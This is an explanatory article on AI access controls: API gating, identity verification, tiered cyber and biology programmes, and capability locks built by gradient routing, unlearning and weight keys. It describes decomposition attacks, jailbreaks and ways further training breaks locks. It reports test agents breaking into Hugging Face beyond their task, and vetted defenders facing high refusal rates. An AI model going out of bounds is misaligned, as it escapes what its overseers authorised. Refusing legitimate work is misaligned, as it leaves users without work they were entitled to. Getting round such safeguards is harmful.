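# Technical access controls on AI models as instruments of political control

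## What access controls on AI models are, and what makes one political

An access control on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any technical or legal means of deciding who may use the model, or which of its abilities they may use. Examples include identity checks for an online service, filters that stop certain answers, functions in a chip that limit what the chip will run, and export controls, which are laws that restrict supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners. Watermarks, hidden signals that let someone with the right detector tell that a model produced a text or picture, are a related measure, although they do not restrict anyone by themselves. Developers and governments mostly defend these measures on grounds of safety, since a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. But anyone who can refuse a dangerous user can also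 refuse a critic, a competitor or a foreigner, and the refusals may look the same from outside.

### Models, weights and APIs

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer trains it on a very large body of examples instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs little more than copying any other large file.

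Most users never have direct access to a model's weights. The developer keeps them on computers it owns or rents and offers an application programming interface (API), through which users send requests online. Chatbot apps work the same way. Because every request goes to the developer, it can stop answering whenever it chooses or whenever a government forces it to. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company moved to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on the day the directive arrived.

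Customers have little recourse when this happens. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits the position of a regulated business that relies on another company's hosted model. The business controls its own case data and can log the model's inputs and outputs. But it does not have the weights and cannot patch the model, and the vendor may change the model behind the interface.

Publishing a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model, is the one access decision a developer cannot reverse, because no one can recall the downloaded copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone determined can find a copy that someone else saved. The developer also cannot force fixes onto those copies, and users can remove the safeguards with some further training. The developer has no log of requests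 either. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) contrasts online access, where a provider can track users and cap their usage, with downloads, whose misuse is hard to track.

Some forms of access fall between fully closed and fully open, such as an API that lets customers adapt a model without receiving its weights. Both releasing and withholding weights have political consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open weights decentralise power, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were released, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed. It also says that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the most capable closed models. Someone cut off from a hosted model therefore loses the newest abilities but can usually still use other AI models.

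### Where a control can sit

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question put to a model: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus to escape antibodies need the answer, so the capability is dual-use, meaning that it can be used to protect people or to harm them.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, treats a deployed model as the product of a trained model and the computing that runs it, and treats that computing as the product of chips. The table applies the question to each stage of this chain, starting with chips.

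| Point | What happens there | Control that can sit there | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Processors do the arithmetic | Export controls on sales; hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in the chip or its firmware that report on or restrict its use | Chipmaker; government, through export law |
| Data centre | Rented or owned machines run the model | Checks on who rents computing power; closing an account | Cloud company; government, by order |
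| Model | The weights turn the question into an answer | Removing dangerous material from the training data; training the model to refuse; a capability lock, which keeps one ability unavailable until an authorised user unlocks it | Developer |
| Interface | The API takes in the question and hands back the answer | API gating, meaning limits by account, identity, place, purpose or type of request; filters; logs | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model; government, by order |
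| Output | The answer goes out into the world | Watermarks and attached data about origin | Developer; whoever holds the detector can read the mark |

Controls low in the chain, such as those on chips and data centres, can affect many users at once but reveal little about what each user is doing. Bengio and colleagues describe hardware mechanisms that can verify whether authorised processes are running on a chip, but note that these cannot monitor every kind of threat. At the interface, the provider has the text of the question and the account that sent it. Anyone wanting to shut out a country or a rival company would probably start with chips and data centres, but shutting out a particular person is done at the interface.

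*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, 2026) found that refusals came mostly from providers' API filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. So when a user complains that "the AI refused", the cause is often a setting someone at the company chose. In the same study, models with room to reason showed some potential to identify more of the real threats.

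No organisation holds all of these controls. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats this as the workable arrangement, with several partly independent centres that each hold a control and watch one another. That is reassuring to anyone worried about a single company or ministry running everything, but less so to users, because any one holder can cut off their access. Governments can also do this without running a control themselves if they can give orders to the company that does. Most of the controls in the table don't reach a person running an open-weight model at home, who is still exposed mainly to controls on the chip.

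### Abilities, people and traces

Restricting what a model can do, restricting who can use it and tracing who uses it are different acts, and a good argument for one may not support another.

If a model should never explain how to make a virus spread faster, the developer can withhold that information from everyone without checking identities. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for biological risk, recommends that developers remove one class of content from the training data and refuse it universally, with an exception for researchers who test the removal. For another class, it recommends access for verified scientists under institutional oversight, so the ability stays in the model and the provider has to decide who qualifies. *BioTIER* also acknowledges that intent is harder to verify than identity, and that users may share or fake credentials.

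Tracing does not restrict anyone at the time it happens. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study and shut down jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Identity verification can also be mostly a tracing measure, even though it appears to restrict access. Wybitul suggests commercial identity checks, which cost under two dollars per user, for moderately risky topics, and says they would mainly provide an audit trail for investigators and some deterrence. Wybitul also says that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A watermark usually traces output to a model, and would trace it to a person only if the provider included something like an account number.

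Real programmes combine all of this. In its special access programme for life science research, OpenAI admits selected institutions, gives them more detailed answers on dual-use topics, still blocks anything associated with weaponisation, and monitors use for abuse. Someone could reasonably accept the block on weapons but object to how OpenAI selects the institutions, or accept both but object to the monitoring.

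### When a control is political

As a working definition, an access control is political when its operator grants or denies access based on loyalty, nationality, rivalry, opinion or favour rather than on the risk it cites. It is also political when the operator decides in a way that prevents outsiders from telling whether the decision was based on that risk or on one of these other grounds.

Nationality is the awkward item on that list because export controls openly depend on it, and it is not always a pretext. A user's country is relevant when the stated risk is that a hostile army will get help designing weapons. It is a poor proxy when the stated risk is a lone amateur assembling a pathogen, since every country has amateurs. A nationality rule therefore always has to be tested against the particular risk, and the same rule can pass for one model and fail for another.

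The clause about secrecy is the more contestable half of the definition, because it counts an honest decision as political if no outsider could confirm that it was honest. Security officials will object, fairly, that some thresholds have to be kept from the public because publishing them would tell an attacker what to avoid. That objection does not apply to a judge or an inspector with a security clearance, and a decision is not political under this clause if even one such person has access to the reasons for it.

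*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, shows why the clause is worth having by comparing two ways a state can gain access to a model. The European Union's AI Office can demand information and run evaluations under published articles of a statute. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of certain frontier models before "trusted partners" get early access. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria, and that labels like "trusted partner" may be "political designations standing in for technical ones", but it does not object to government access itself.

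### Five questions and a refused virologist

The definition becomes usable as a set of questions to put to any control:

1. What risk does the operator name?
2. Does the criterion for access track that risk?
3. Who decides?
4. Can an outsider check the decision?
5. Can the person refused appeal?

In a hypothetical case, a virologist at a three-year-old public institute in Paraguay applies to use a model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. The variants are meant to evade the immunity that some patients already have. A week later, the provider replies in one line that the application does not meet its safety requirements.

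The provider named no risk in that line, though it could easily have done so. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists ways to misuse eight types of biological tool and sorts tools into four risk levels. Its example of medium risk is nearly the same as this model: a tool that can design ways to evade immunity but is unlikely to work for other viruses.

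Whether the criterion tracks the risk depends on what the provider checked. For a medium-risk tool behind an API, Carter and Butchello would ask for an identifiable user with a link to a relevant institution or group. For a download of the whole model, they would add a stricter identity check, signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, and a reason for wanting the tool. Suppose an automatic check rejected the institute's address because it uses a commercial email service. That criterion would be clumsy and unfair, but not political. Carter and Butchello write that tests of legitimacy often favour established and well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

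A provider might accept academic applicants from only one country. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes something close to this, an academic plan for labs at US universities, with a separate route for organisations that have business contracts. Such a restriction may have commercial or legal reasons, which can be identified by asking what risk it addresses. But if a provider cites safety when it rejects a virologist because someone at the company remembered an article in which the virologist attacked it, safety is a pretext.

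At present, the company that provides a model usually decides who has access to it. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company can suspend or end access without refund "in its sole discretion". *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes using research institutions as trusted anchors for the checks, which would probably help a virologist at an old university more than one at a new institute.

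OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind, sets out the principles for judging applicants, including public benefit, safety oversight and secure handling of accounts. An outsider can judge whether these principles fit the risk, but would need a record of who applied, who got in and why to judge whether the company follows them. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, wants clear and objective criteria set in advance for its own AI platform, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get access. The virologist could then at least compare the refusal with those criteria.

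The most obvious omission is an appeal process. OpenAI's biology terms set out none, and the GPT-Rosalind form tells unsuccessful applicants only that they may be eligible later. Wybitul proposes manual approval for researchers who face structural barriers, which would address the email problem but would not prevent a refusal motivated by a grudge unless the approver worked for someone else. The virologist sees the same one-line message in every version of the example.

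### Who should hold the controls

Restricting access is not in itself political abuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic cut off researchers who had got round its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. The company did not know whether they were seeking a pathogen. The decision looks defensible because hiding the purpose of advanced biology work bears directly on the risk of biological weapons. Getting round a country block is weaker evidence of that risk, since it may show only that someone wanted a product the company does not offer where they live.

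People disagree about who should hold such powers. Some would leave them with developers, who keep the model and give users different levels of access. *Structured access* (2022) argues for this and denies that it must centralise power in technology companies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a narrower option, in which nearly everyone can use the model and permission is checked only when a user tries to use a dual-use capability. Others look to government. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) cites a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as favouring government power to block or reverse releases that fail safety standards, and Anthropic itself wants the state to have a blocking power under a transparent statutory process. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms would build the control into chips, where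 it is harder to evade by switching providers. Supporters of watermarking would mark what models produce rather than restrict users. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) rejects the premise that centralised access is the safe choice, because it lets a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do.

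## The case for developers grading access by user

Developers who grade access let some users do more with a model than others. The clearest argument for this comes from cybersecurity. Suppose a model can find a flaw in a web browser and write an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in. The browser's maker could use that ability to repair the flaw, and a criminal could use it to steal from the browser's users. Giving the ability to everyone would help the criminal, but withholding it would leave the flaw in place until somebody else found it. Supporters of graded access would give the ability to people who can show that they defend software, which they say is less restrictive than withholding the model.

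That comparison holds only if the developer would otherwise have withheld the model, because graded access is more restrictive than an open release. This condition seems to hold in the best-known case of 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not plan to make it generally available.

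### From staged release to tiers

Developers restricted access to models well before any model could hack. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the next months and the full model that November. This staged release delayed the weights for the general public, but a few partner institutions received larger versions early so that they could study misuse, which was already a small step towards grading access by user.

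Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed a permanent arrangement in place of the waiting. According to Toh and Jain's summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer offers a model's abilities through a controlled interface, where it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. A provider that discovers it has approved a criminal can quickly close the account.

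In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic set up formal programmes that grade access by user for security work. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. In August it set up two tiers, Blue and Red, within its wider Daybreak programme, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Anthropic began in April with Project Glasswing, a closed group of chosen organisations. In October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*, it moved those members into the top tier of an expanded scheme that others can apply to join.

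| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
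| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | General models without the usual cyber filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Models trained to refuse less, for exploit and vulnerability research |

More developers are grading access by user. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is open to vetted life scientists as well as to cyber defenders.

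### Why defenders should come first

The companies consider the matter urgent because they expect other developers to catch up soon. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time left a "defender's window". If the forecast is right, attackers will get these abilities anyway, and developers can influence only how long defenders have them first.

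Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. Anthropic's own researchers had already used the model to find a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These results are the best evidence that supporters of graded access have, because withholding the model would have left many of these flaws for later. But the results only concern finding flaws. Anthropic writes that the bottleneck has moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them, so defenders will lose some of the head start Glasswing gives them unless repairs speed up too.

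In 2025 researchers developed the idea of favouring defenders into a more systematic approach called differential access. The developer assesses what the model can do, sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source code, and then rates possible recipients by how securely they could handle the model and how much other people rely on them. It promotes low-risk abilities widely, puts identity checks and finer controls around riskier ones, and limits the most dangerous to a select few, who might then run simulated attacks as a service for everybody else. Even under the strictest setting, defenders should keep an advantage over attackers.

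The proposal also criticises developers for looking mainly at how people could misuse an ability and rarely at which defenders could safely adopt it. A wrongly refused defender falls behind attackers who use open or stolen models. That seems right, but a small hospital with old computers and no security staff, a typical victim of ransomware, would be rated badly for secure handling. The usual answer is to protect such places through a supplier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services. A hospital that can pay for these gets some protection, though OpenAI says the approved partner keeps access to the model and does not pass it to the customer.

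Similar proposals exist for biology. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper proposes that developers vet users and their purposes before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that developers check who a customer is before sharing hazardous knowledge, such as advanced virology, that the model refuses to give the public.

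### How a provider gates an API

To see how the gates work, suppose a four-person firm applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access. The firm does penetration testing, which means it breaks into clients' systems with their permission to find weak points.

The firm first needs an account. Approval applies only to that organisation's account, so the provider knows which customer sent each request. For its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved networks by default.

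The person applying must then pass an identity check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, and the applicant may have to take a live selfie. The firm also provides its legal name, address and registration number.

The provider then applies its country and ownership rules. A country rule depends on where the customer is, and an ownership rule extends it to companies that operate elsewhere but are controlled by owners in an excluded country. Without the ownership rule, a barred company could apply through a foreign subsidiary. In September 2025 Anthropic began barring companies that are more than half owned from places it does not serve, such as China. OpenAI's terms for its cyber programme forbid using the service to assist sanctioned entities.

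Next, the firm has to say what it will use the model for and prove that this is its trade. An established company can cite an industry accreditation. A small firm without one must show Anthropic a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To work for clients, which is its whole business, the firm must apply again for each service it sells. OpenAI treats false or outdated information on its form as a material breach of contract.

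Once the firm has been admitted, automatic classifiers score its requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. The provider decides what score triggers a block and loosens the settings for higher tiers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 service responded to a request for an exploit by flagging the chat as a possible risk or offering safer help. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender but declined to run it against a live website, which required GPT-5.5-Cyber.

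Rate limits cap how much an account can send in a given time. They don't stop a single well-chosen question, but they slow down someone trying thousands of phrasings to get past a filter. Anthropic also limits the firm to 75 user seats. If the firm exceeds that number, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

The provider keeps records of all this. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention so that it can watch for misuse, but exempts some organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company's more permissive models may not be available with "zero data retention", where the provider stores nothing.

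The last control is suspension, which the provider can impose at any time. OpenAI's cyber and biology terms both let it suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. Anthropic reserves the right, also at its sole discretion, to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### One harmful request in ten thousand

Providers could drop much of this if filters alone were accurate enough. A made-up example shows how far they are from that. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests, along with 1% of 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The share of blocks that are right is:

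95 / (95 + 9,999) = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.94%

More than 99 in 100 blocks affect someone who did nothing wrong. The filter has some use, since a flagged request is about 94 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. But the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is only one in 10,000, so most flagged requests are still harmless. For half of the blocks to be right, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless request in 10,500 while catching 95% of the harmful ones.

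Some providers might still accept the original filter. It blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one, which could be justified if the harmful request might lead to an epidemic. Blocking harmless requests is harder to justify in cybersecurity, where many of the blocked users are defenders and a block can leave a flaw unfixed for longer.

If the provider knows who is asking, a much larger share of the filter's blocks can be correct. Suppose security professionals sent 9,000 of the 9,999 harmless requests that the filter flagged, which is plausible because their work looks like an attack. The provider verifies these people and stops filtering their requests. Suppose also that 5 of the 95 harmful requests the filter caught came from verified accounts, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The filter now blocks 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so 8.3% of its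 blocks are correct, almost nine times the earlier share, but five harmful requests that it used to stop now get through.

This is the main technical reason providers judge people as well as requests. Anthropic wrote in June that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone, and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

Developers that grade access by user need information about their users. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this approach to the know-your-customer rules for banks. Banks identify each customer, learn what normal activity looks like and look harder at risky customers. According to Helton, one consequence is that people can no longer do offensive security research from an anonymous account.

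Persona, an identity-checking company, stores the ID photos and selfies for Anthropic, which can view the records there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them and discloses them only where the law requires it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the check also turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber programme has used Persona too. The same contractor has therefore handled identity documents for both companies' security researchers.

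Names and logs together are more sensitive than either alone, because they can reveal which researcher was probing which product and what they found. A government that wanted to know who was analyzing its spyware could try to get that record by court order. Graded access reduces the number of people a provider wrongly blocks, but partly by keeping records on the people it lets in.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In July, agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into the hosting site Hugging Face while pursuing a task. Riley reports that OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it by surrounding a hard task with easy targets that were off limits. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for the previous model. This large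 improvement came from training the model, and identity checks could not have produced it.

### How the companies choose members

Anthropic first chose users by how important their software was. Glasswing's eleven launch partners included three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. In June the company added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

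That criterion tracks the risk fairly well. It also favours very large organisations almost by definition, and outsiders can't check the estimates or learn who narrowly missed. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. This doesn't show favouritism, since any sensible list of critical software companies would include all three. Google also competes directly with Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic used the scheme to keep rivals out.

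OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate the process over time, and it aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It applies this principle less fully towards the top of the programme. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved Daybreak Red customers, although it planned to extend access to the whole tier within weeks.

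Anthropic has moved the other way, from a chosen group to published requirements. It lists the evidence it accepts from each kind of applicant, which is the most useful part of either programme for someone who wants to know in advance whether they will qualify. The process can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The newsletter's guess is that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or credited discoveries of flaws. If so, a talented newcomer with no publications and no employer is in much the same position as the virologist at the new institute.

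### Wrong refusals and ways to contest them

Many defenders, approved or not, still run into refusals. Axios reported in August that defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI has published figures from an internal test of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue access, the same model completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%.

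These figures don't measure false refusals, because refusing such a request is a mistake only if the person asking has permission to do the work, and a test made of prompts cannot settle that. Blue access removes OpenAI's filters, yet the completion rate barely changed, so the model's own training must account for nearly all of the refusals. A defender who passes the checks for Blue and then asks for advanced exploit work will therefore notice almost no difference. In Wintermute's biology study, by contrast, most of the refusals came from filters.

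The closest figure to a false-refusal rate is for the previous Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the same requests. It refused the rest, even though OpenAI built it for specialists it had already vetted and these were the kind of requests they would send. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers complained of persistent refusals.

A wrongly refused user has a few options, depending on the kind of refusal, and all of them go through the company that made the decision. In September Anthropic (2026) pointed approved members of its cyber programme to a form for reporting false positives, and said its team would review the specific block. Someone whose account Anthropic has banned can appeal to the company's Safeguards team. A rejected applicant to the cyber programme can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic's instructions for rejected applicants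 mention no appeal. In OpenAI's demonstration, the notice on a blocked chat suggested rephrasing the request or joining the trusted-access programme.

### Whether a company has the right to choose

The most serious objection is to a company's authority to grade users, more than to its accuracy. A company that decides who may use a powerful hacking model also decides who gets to prepare for attacks by such models, and some of the possible users are states or act for them. Critics of Glasswing argue that no private firm has a mandate for this. Even an attractive rule, such as favouring defenders in democracies, would leave the company to decide which countries count as democracies, what to do about an ally whose elections are becoming less free, and which side to help where two governments claim the same territory. Under a narrower rule, such as favouring credible defenders, the company would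 still have to decide who is credible. An American company may think first of the firms that run software for American consumers, while a citizen of a mid-sized country may trust the national cybersecurity agency more.

Anthropic has already had to make choices of this kind. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Each of these bears on the risk of misuse and also requires a judgement about governments. By early December the list was gone from the page. Anthropic may still apply the same factors, but applicants can no longer read them there. OpenAI has a government track limited to defensive work for an "approved government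 mission", and OpenAI decides which missions to approve.

Choosing between rivals is less dramatic and probably more common. A security company inside one of these programmes can sell services built on a model that its competitors cannot use. A developer that admits one company in March and its rival in September has moved business from the second to the first, even if the developer only meant to be careful.

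Supporters reply that the developer has to decide who gets access before the law does. When training produces a dangerous model, only the company has the weights. Whether it releases the model to everyone, to some people or to no one, it is deciding who will be safer, so if it has no mandate to choose among users, it has no mandate for the other options either. A legislature might need years to write criteria, while Anthropic expected the advantage over attackers to last months. Toh and Jain, who want public bodies to run access tiers, concede that developers can act fast and that thresholds set in statute are slow and coarse. They would have an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify the tiers.

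The reply is a good defence of acting first, but a much weaker defence of a company keeping the decision to itself afterwards. It gives no reason for hiding the criteria or failing to count refusals, since a company could publish its criteria and the number of refusals without waiting for a law. OpenAI did give the US and British government AI institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, but it asked them to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, not to check who was given access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the ideal home for work like Glasswing in the medium term. Six months later it expanded its own programme instead, and it now reviews every applicant for the top tier together with the US government.

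## The case for locking single capabilities inside a model

If only one of a model's abilities is dangerous, restricting access to the whole model blocks more than it needs to. As Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argue in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the provider must then either give a user everything the model can do or give that user a weaker model for every task. A historian who wants help with an archive may get worse help because the best model can also help with virology. A capability lock would withhold only the virology. A vaccine laboratory could unlock it without also getting hacking capabilities, and the provider would need identity documents only from people who want the locked ability.

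The case for locking single capabilities depends on developers being able to separate one ability from the rest, which researchers have got better at since 2025. It also assumes that whoever chooses which abilities to lock does so honestly, and no training method can guarantee that.

### Permission by subject

Wybitul's 2025 framework describes how a provider could run such locks on a hosted model. With help from experts, the provider sorts sensitive topics into categories by field and risk, and decides what check, if any, each requires. In the biology example, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. The system classifies the model's answer as the model produces it and looks up whether the user holds the right credential. If the user lacks the credential and the classification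 is confident, the system refuses and names the missing credential. If the classification is doubtful, it might release the answer after extra logging and a safety review.

Wybitul wants ambiguous requests refused by default because of decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a forbidden question into a series of innocent-looking ones. Legitimate users can only gain where the model would have refused them anyway, but they lose something where it used to answer everyone. Wybitul estimates from Claude usage data that even a crude system requiring verification for every pathogen question would affect only 0.85% of queries. Microbiologists probably ask a good share of those questions, so a larger percentage of their queries would be affected.

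Wybitul's framework is a proposal without experiments, and the estimate is its only original evidence. Its boldest part would store each restricted subject in a separate module inside the model and check the user's credential whenever that module switched on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. This design was theoretical in 2025, but several groups have since built parts of it.

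### How to build a lock

The simplest lock is a password. In *Identity Lock* (2025), the developer trains the model to answer correctly when a request contains certain "wake words" and to refuse otherwise. The same weights contain both the ability and the trained refusal. *Locket* (2025) notes that customers can guess or share such passwords, and that anyone who holds the weights can reactivate the ability with further training.

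*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) moves the credential out of the prompt. The key is a list of swaps between components in different layers of the network, affecting about 5% of the weights. The developer publishes all the weights, and anyone can run them as an ordinary model. Someone with the key can rearrange them into a second model, which the developer has trained further on restricted material. Even for a model with 100 billion weights, the key would be less than 300 kilobytes, so an approved user could email it to an unapproved one. The developer could not then withdraw it, because it would work on every published copy.

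Another approach confines the restricted knowledge to one part of the network. When a model learns from a piece of text, the training program calculates a correction, called a gradient, for every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections, so that text about virology mostly changes weights that the developer has set aside for virology. Deleting those weights later removes most of what the model learned from that text. Roland and colleagues' version, called GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer. If x is what the layer receives, its output is:

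core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the provider has switched that module on and 0 otherwise. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from a single training run.

GRAM has to be in place when training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. In these models, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The paper's method, REX, copies the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on ordinary text, and the developer then removes the copies from the public version.

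Unlearning also starts from a finished model, but adjusts its existing weights until the model does badly on the chosen subject. The provider could serve that version to the public and keep the original for approved users.

Finally, the developer can train a base model without the subject and put the subject in an add-on, a small set of extra weights that the provider attaches for approved users. The developer can also serve those users a separate, less restricted model, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

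| Method | What the developer trains | Where the ability sits | What unlocks it | If the developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | One model, to answer with the password and refuse without it | Throughout the shared weights | The right words in the prompt | Further training can break the lock |
| Key to the weights | Two arrangements of the same weights | In the released weights, out of order | The list of swaps | Lock held in small tests; a leaked key opens every copy |
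| Gradient routing | Separate parts on separate subjects | Mostly in a removable module | Provider switches the module on | Lock can hold if the developer deletes the module first |
| Unlearning | A finished model, to do badly on the subject | Often still in the weights, suppressed | Access to the original model | Further training usually breaks the lock |
| Add-on | A base without the subject, then extra weights | In the add-on | Provider attaches it | Lock can hold if the developer keeps the add-on back |
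| Less restricted model | A second version that refuses less | Often in both versions | Provider sends the user to the second version | Further training can remove the public version's refusals |

### What the experiments found

The main experiments measure different things. Roland and colleagues compare a model with an ordinary model at different points in the ordinary model's training. A score of 1 means the model is as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training. Jin and colleagues use multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores 25%. *Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), counts how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model must be trained on to relearn the subject.

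| Experiment | Model size, in weights | Locked ability | Other abilities | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 254 million | Weaker than after filtering out biology articles, at equal general skill | General learning 6% slower | 92 million tokens to relearn biology, against 13 million after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues, story topics | 26 million | 0.95 with the module, 0.77 without | 0.94 | 0.86 |
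| Jin and colleagues, biosecurity (Qwen3.5) | 35 billion | 80.8% with the added experts, 32.4% without | 80.1% with, 77.2% without | 42.8% |
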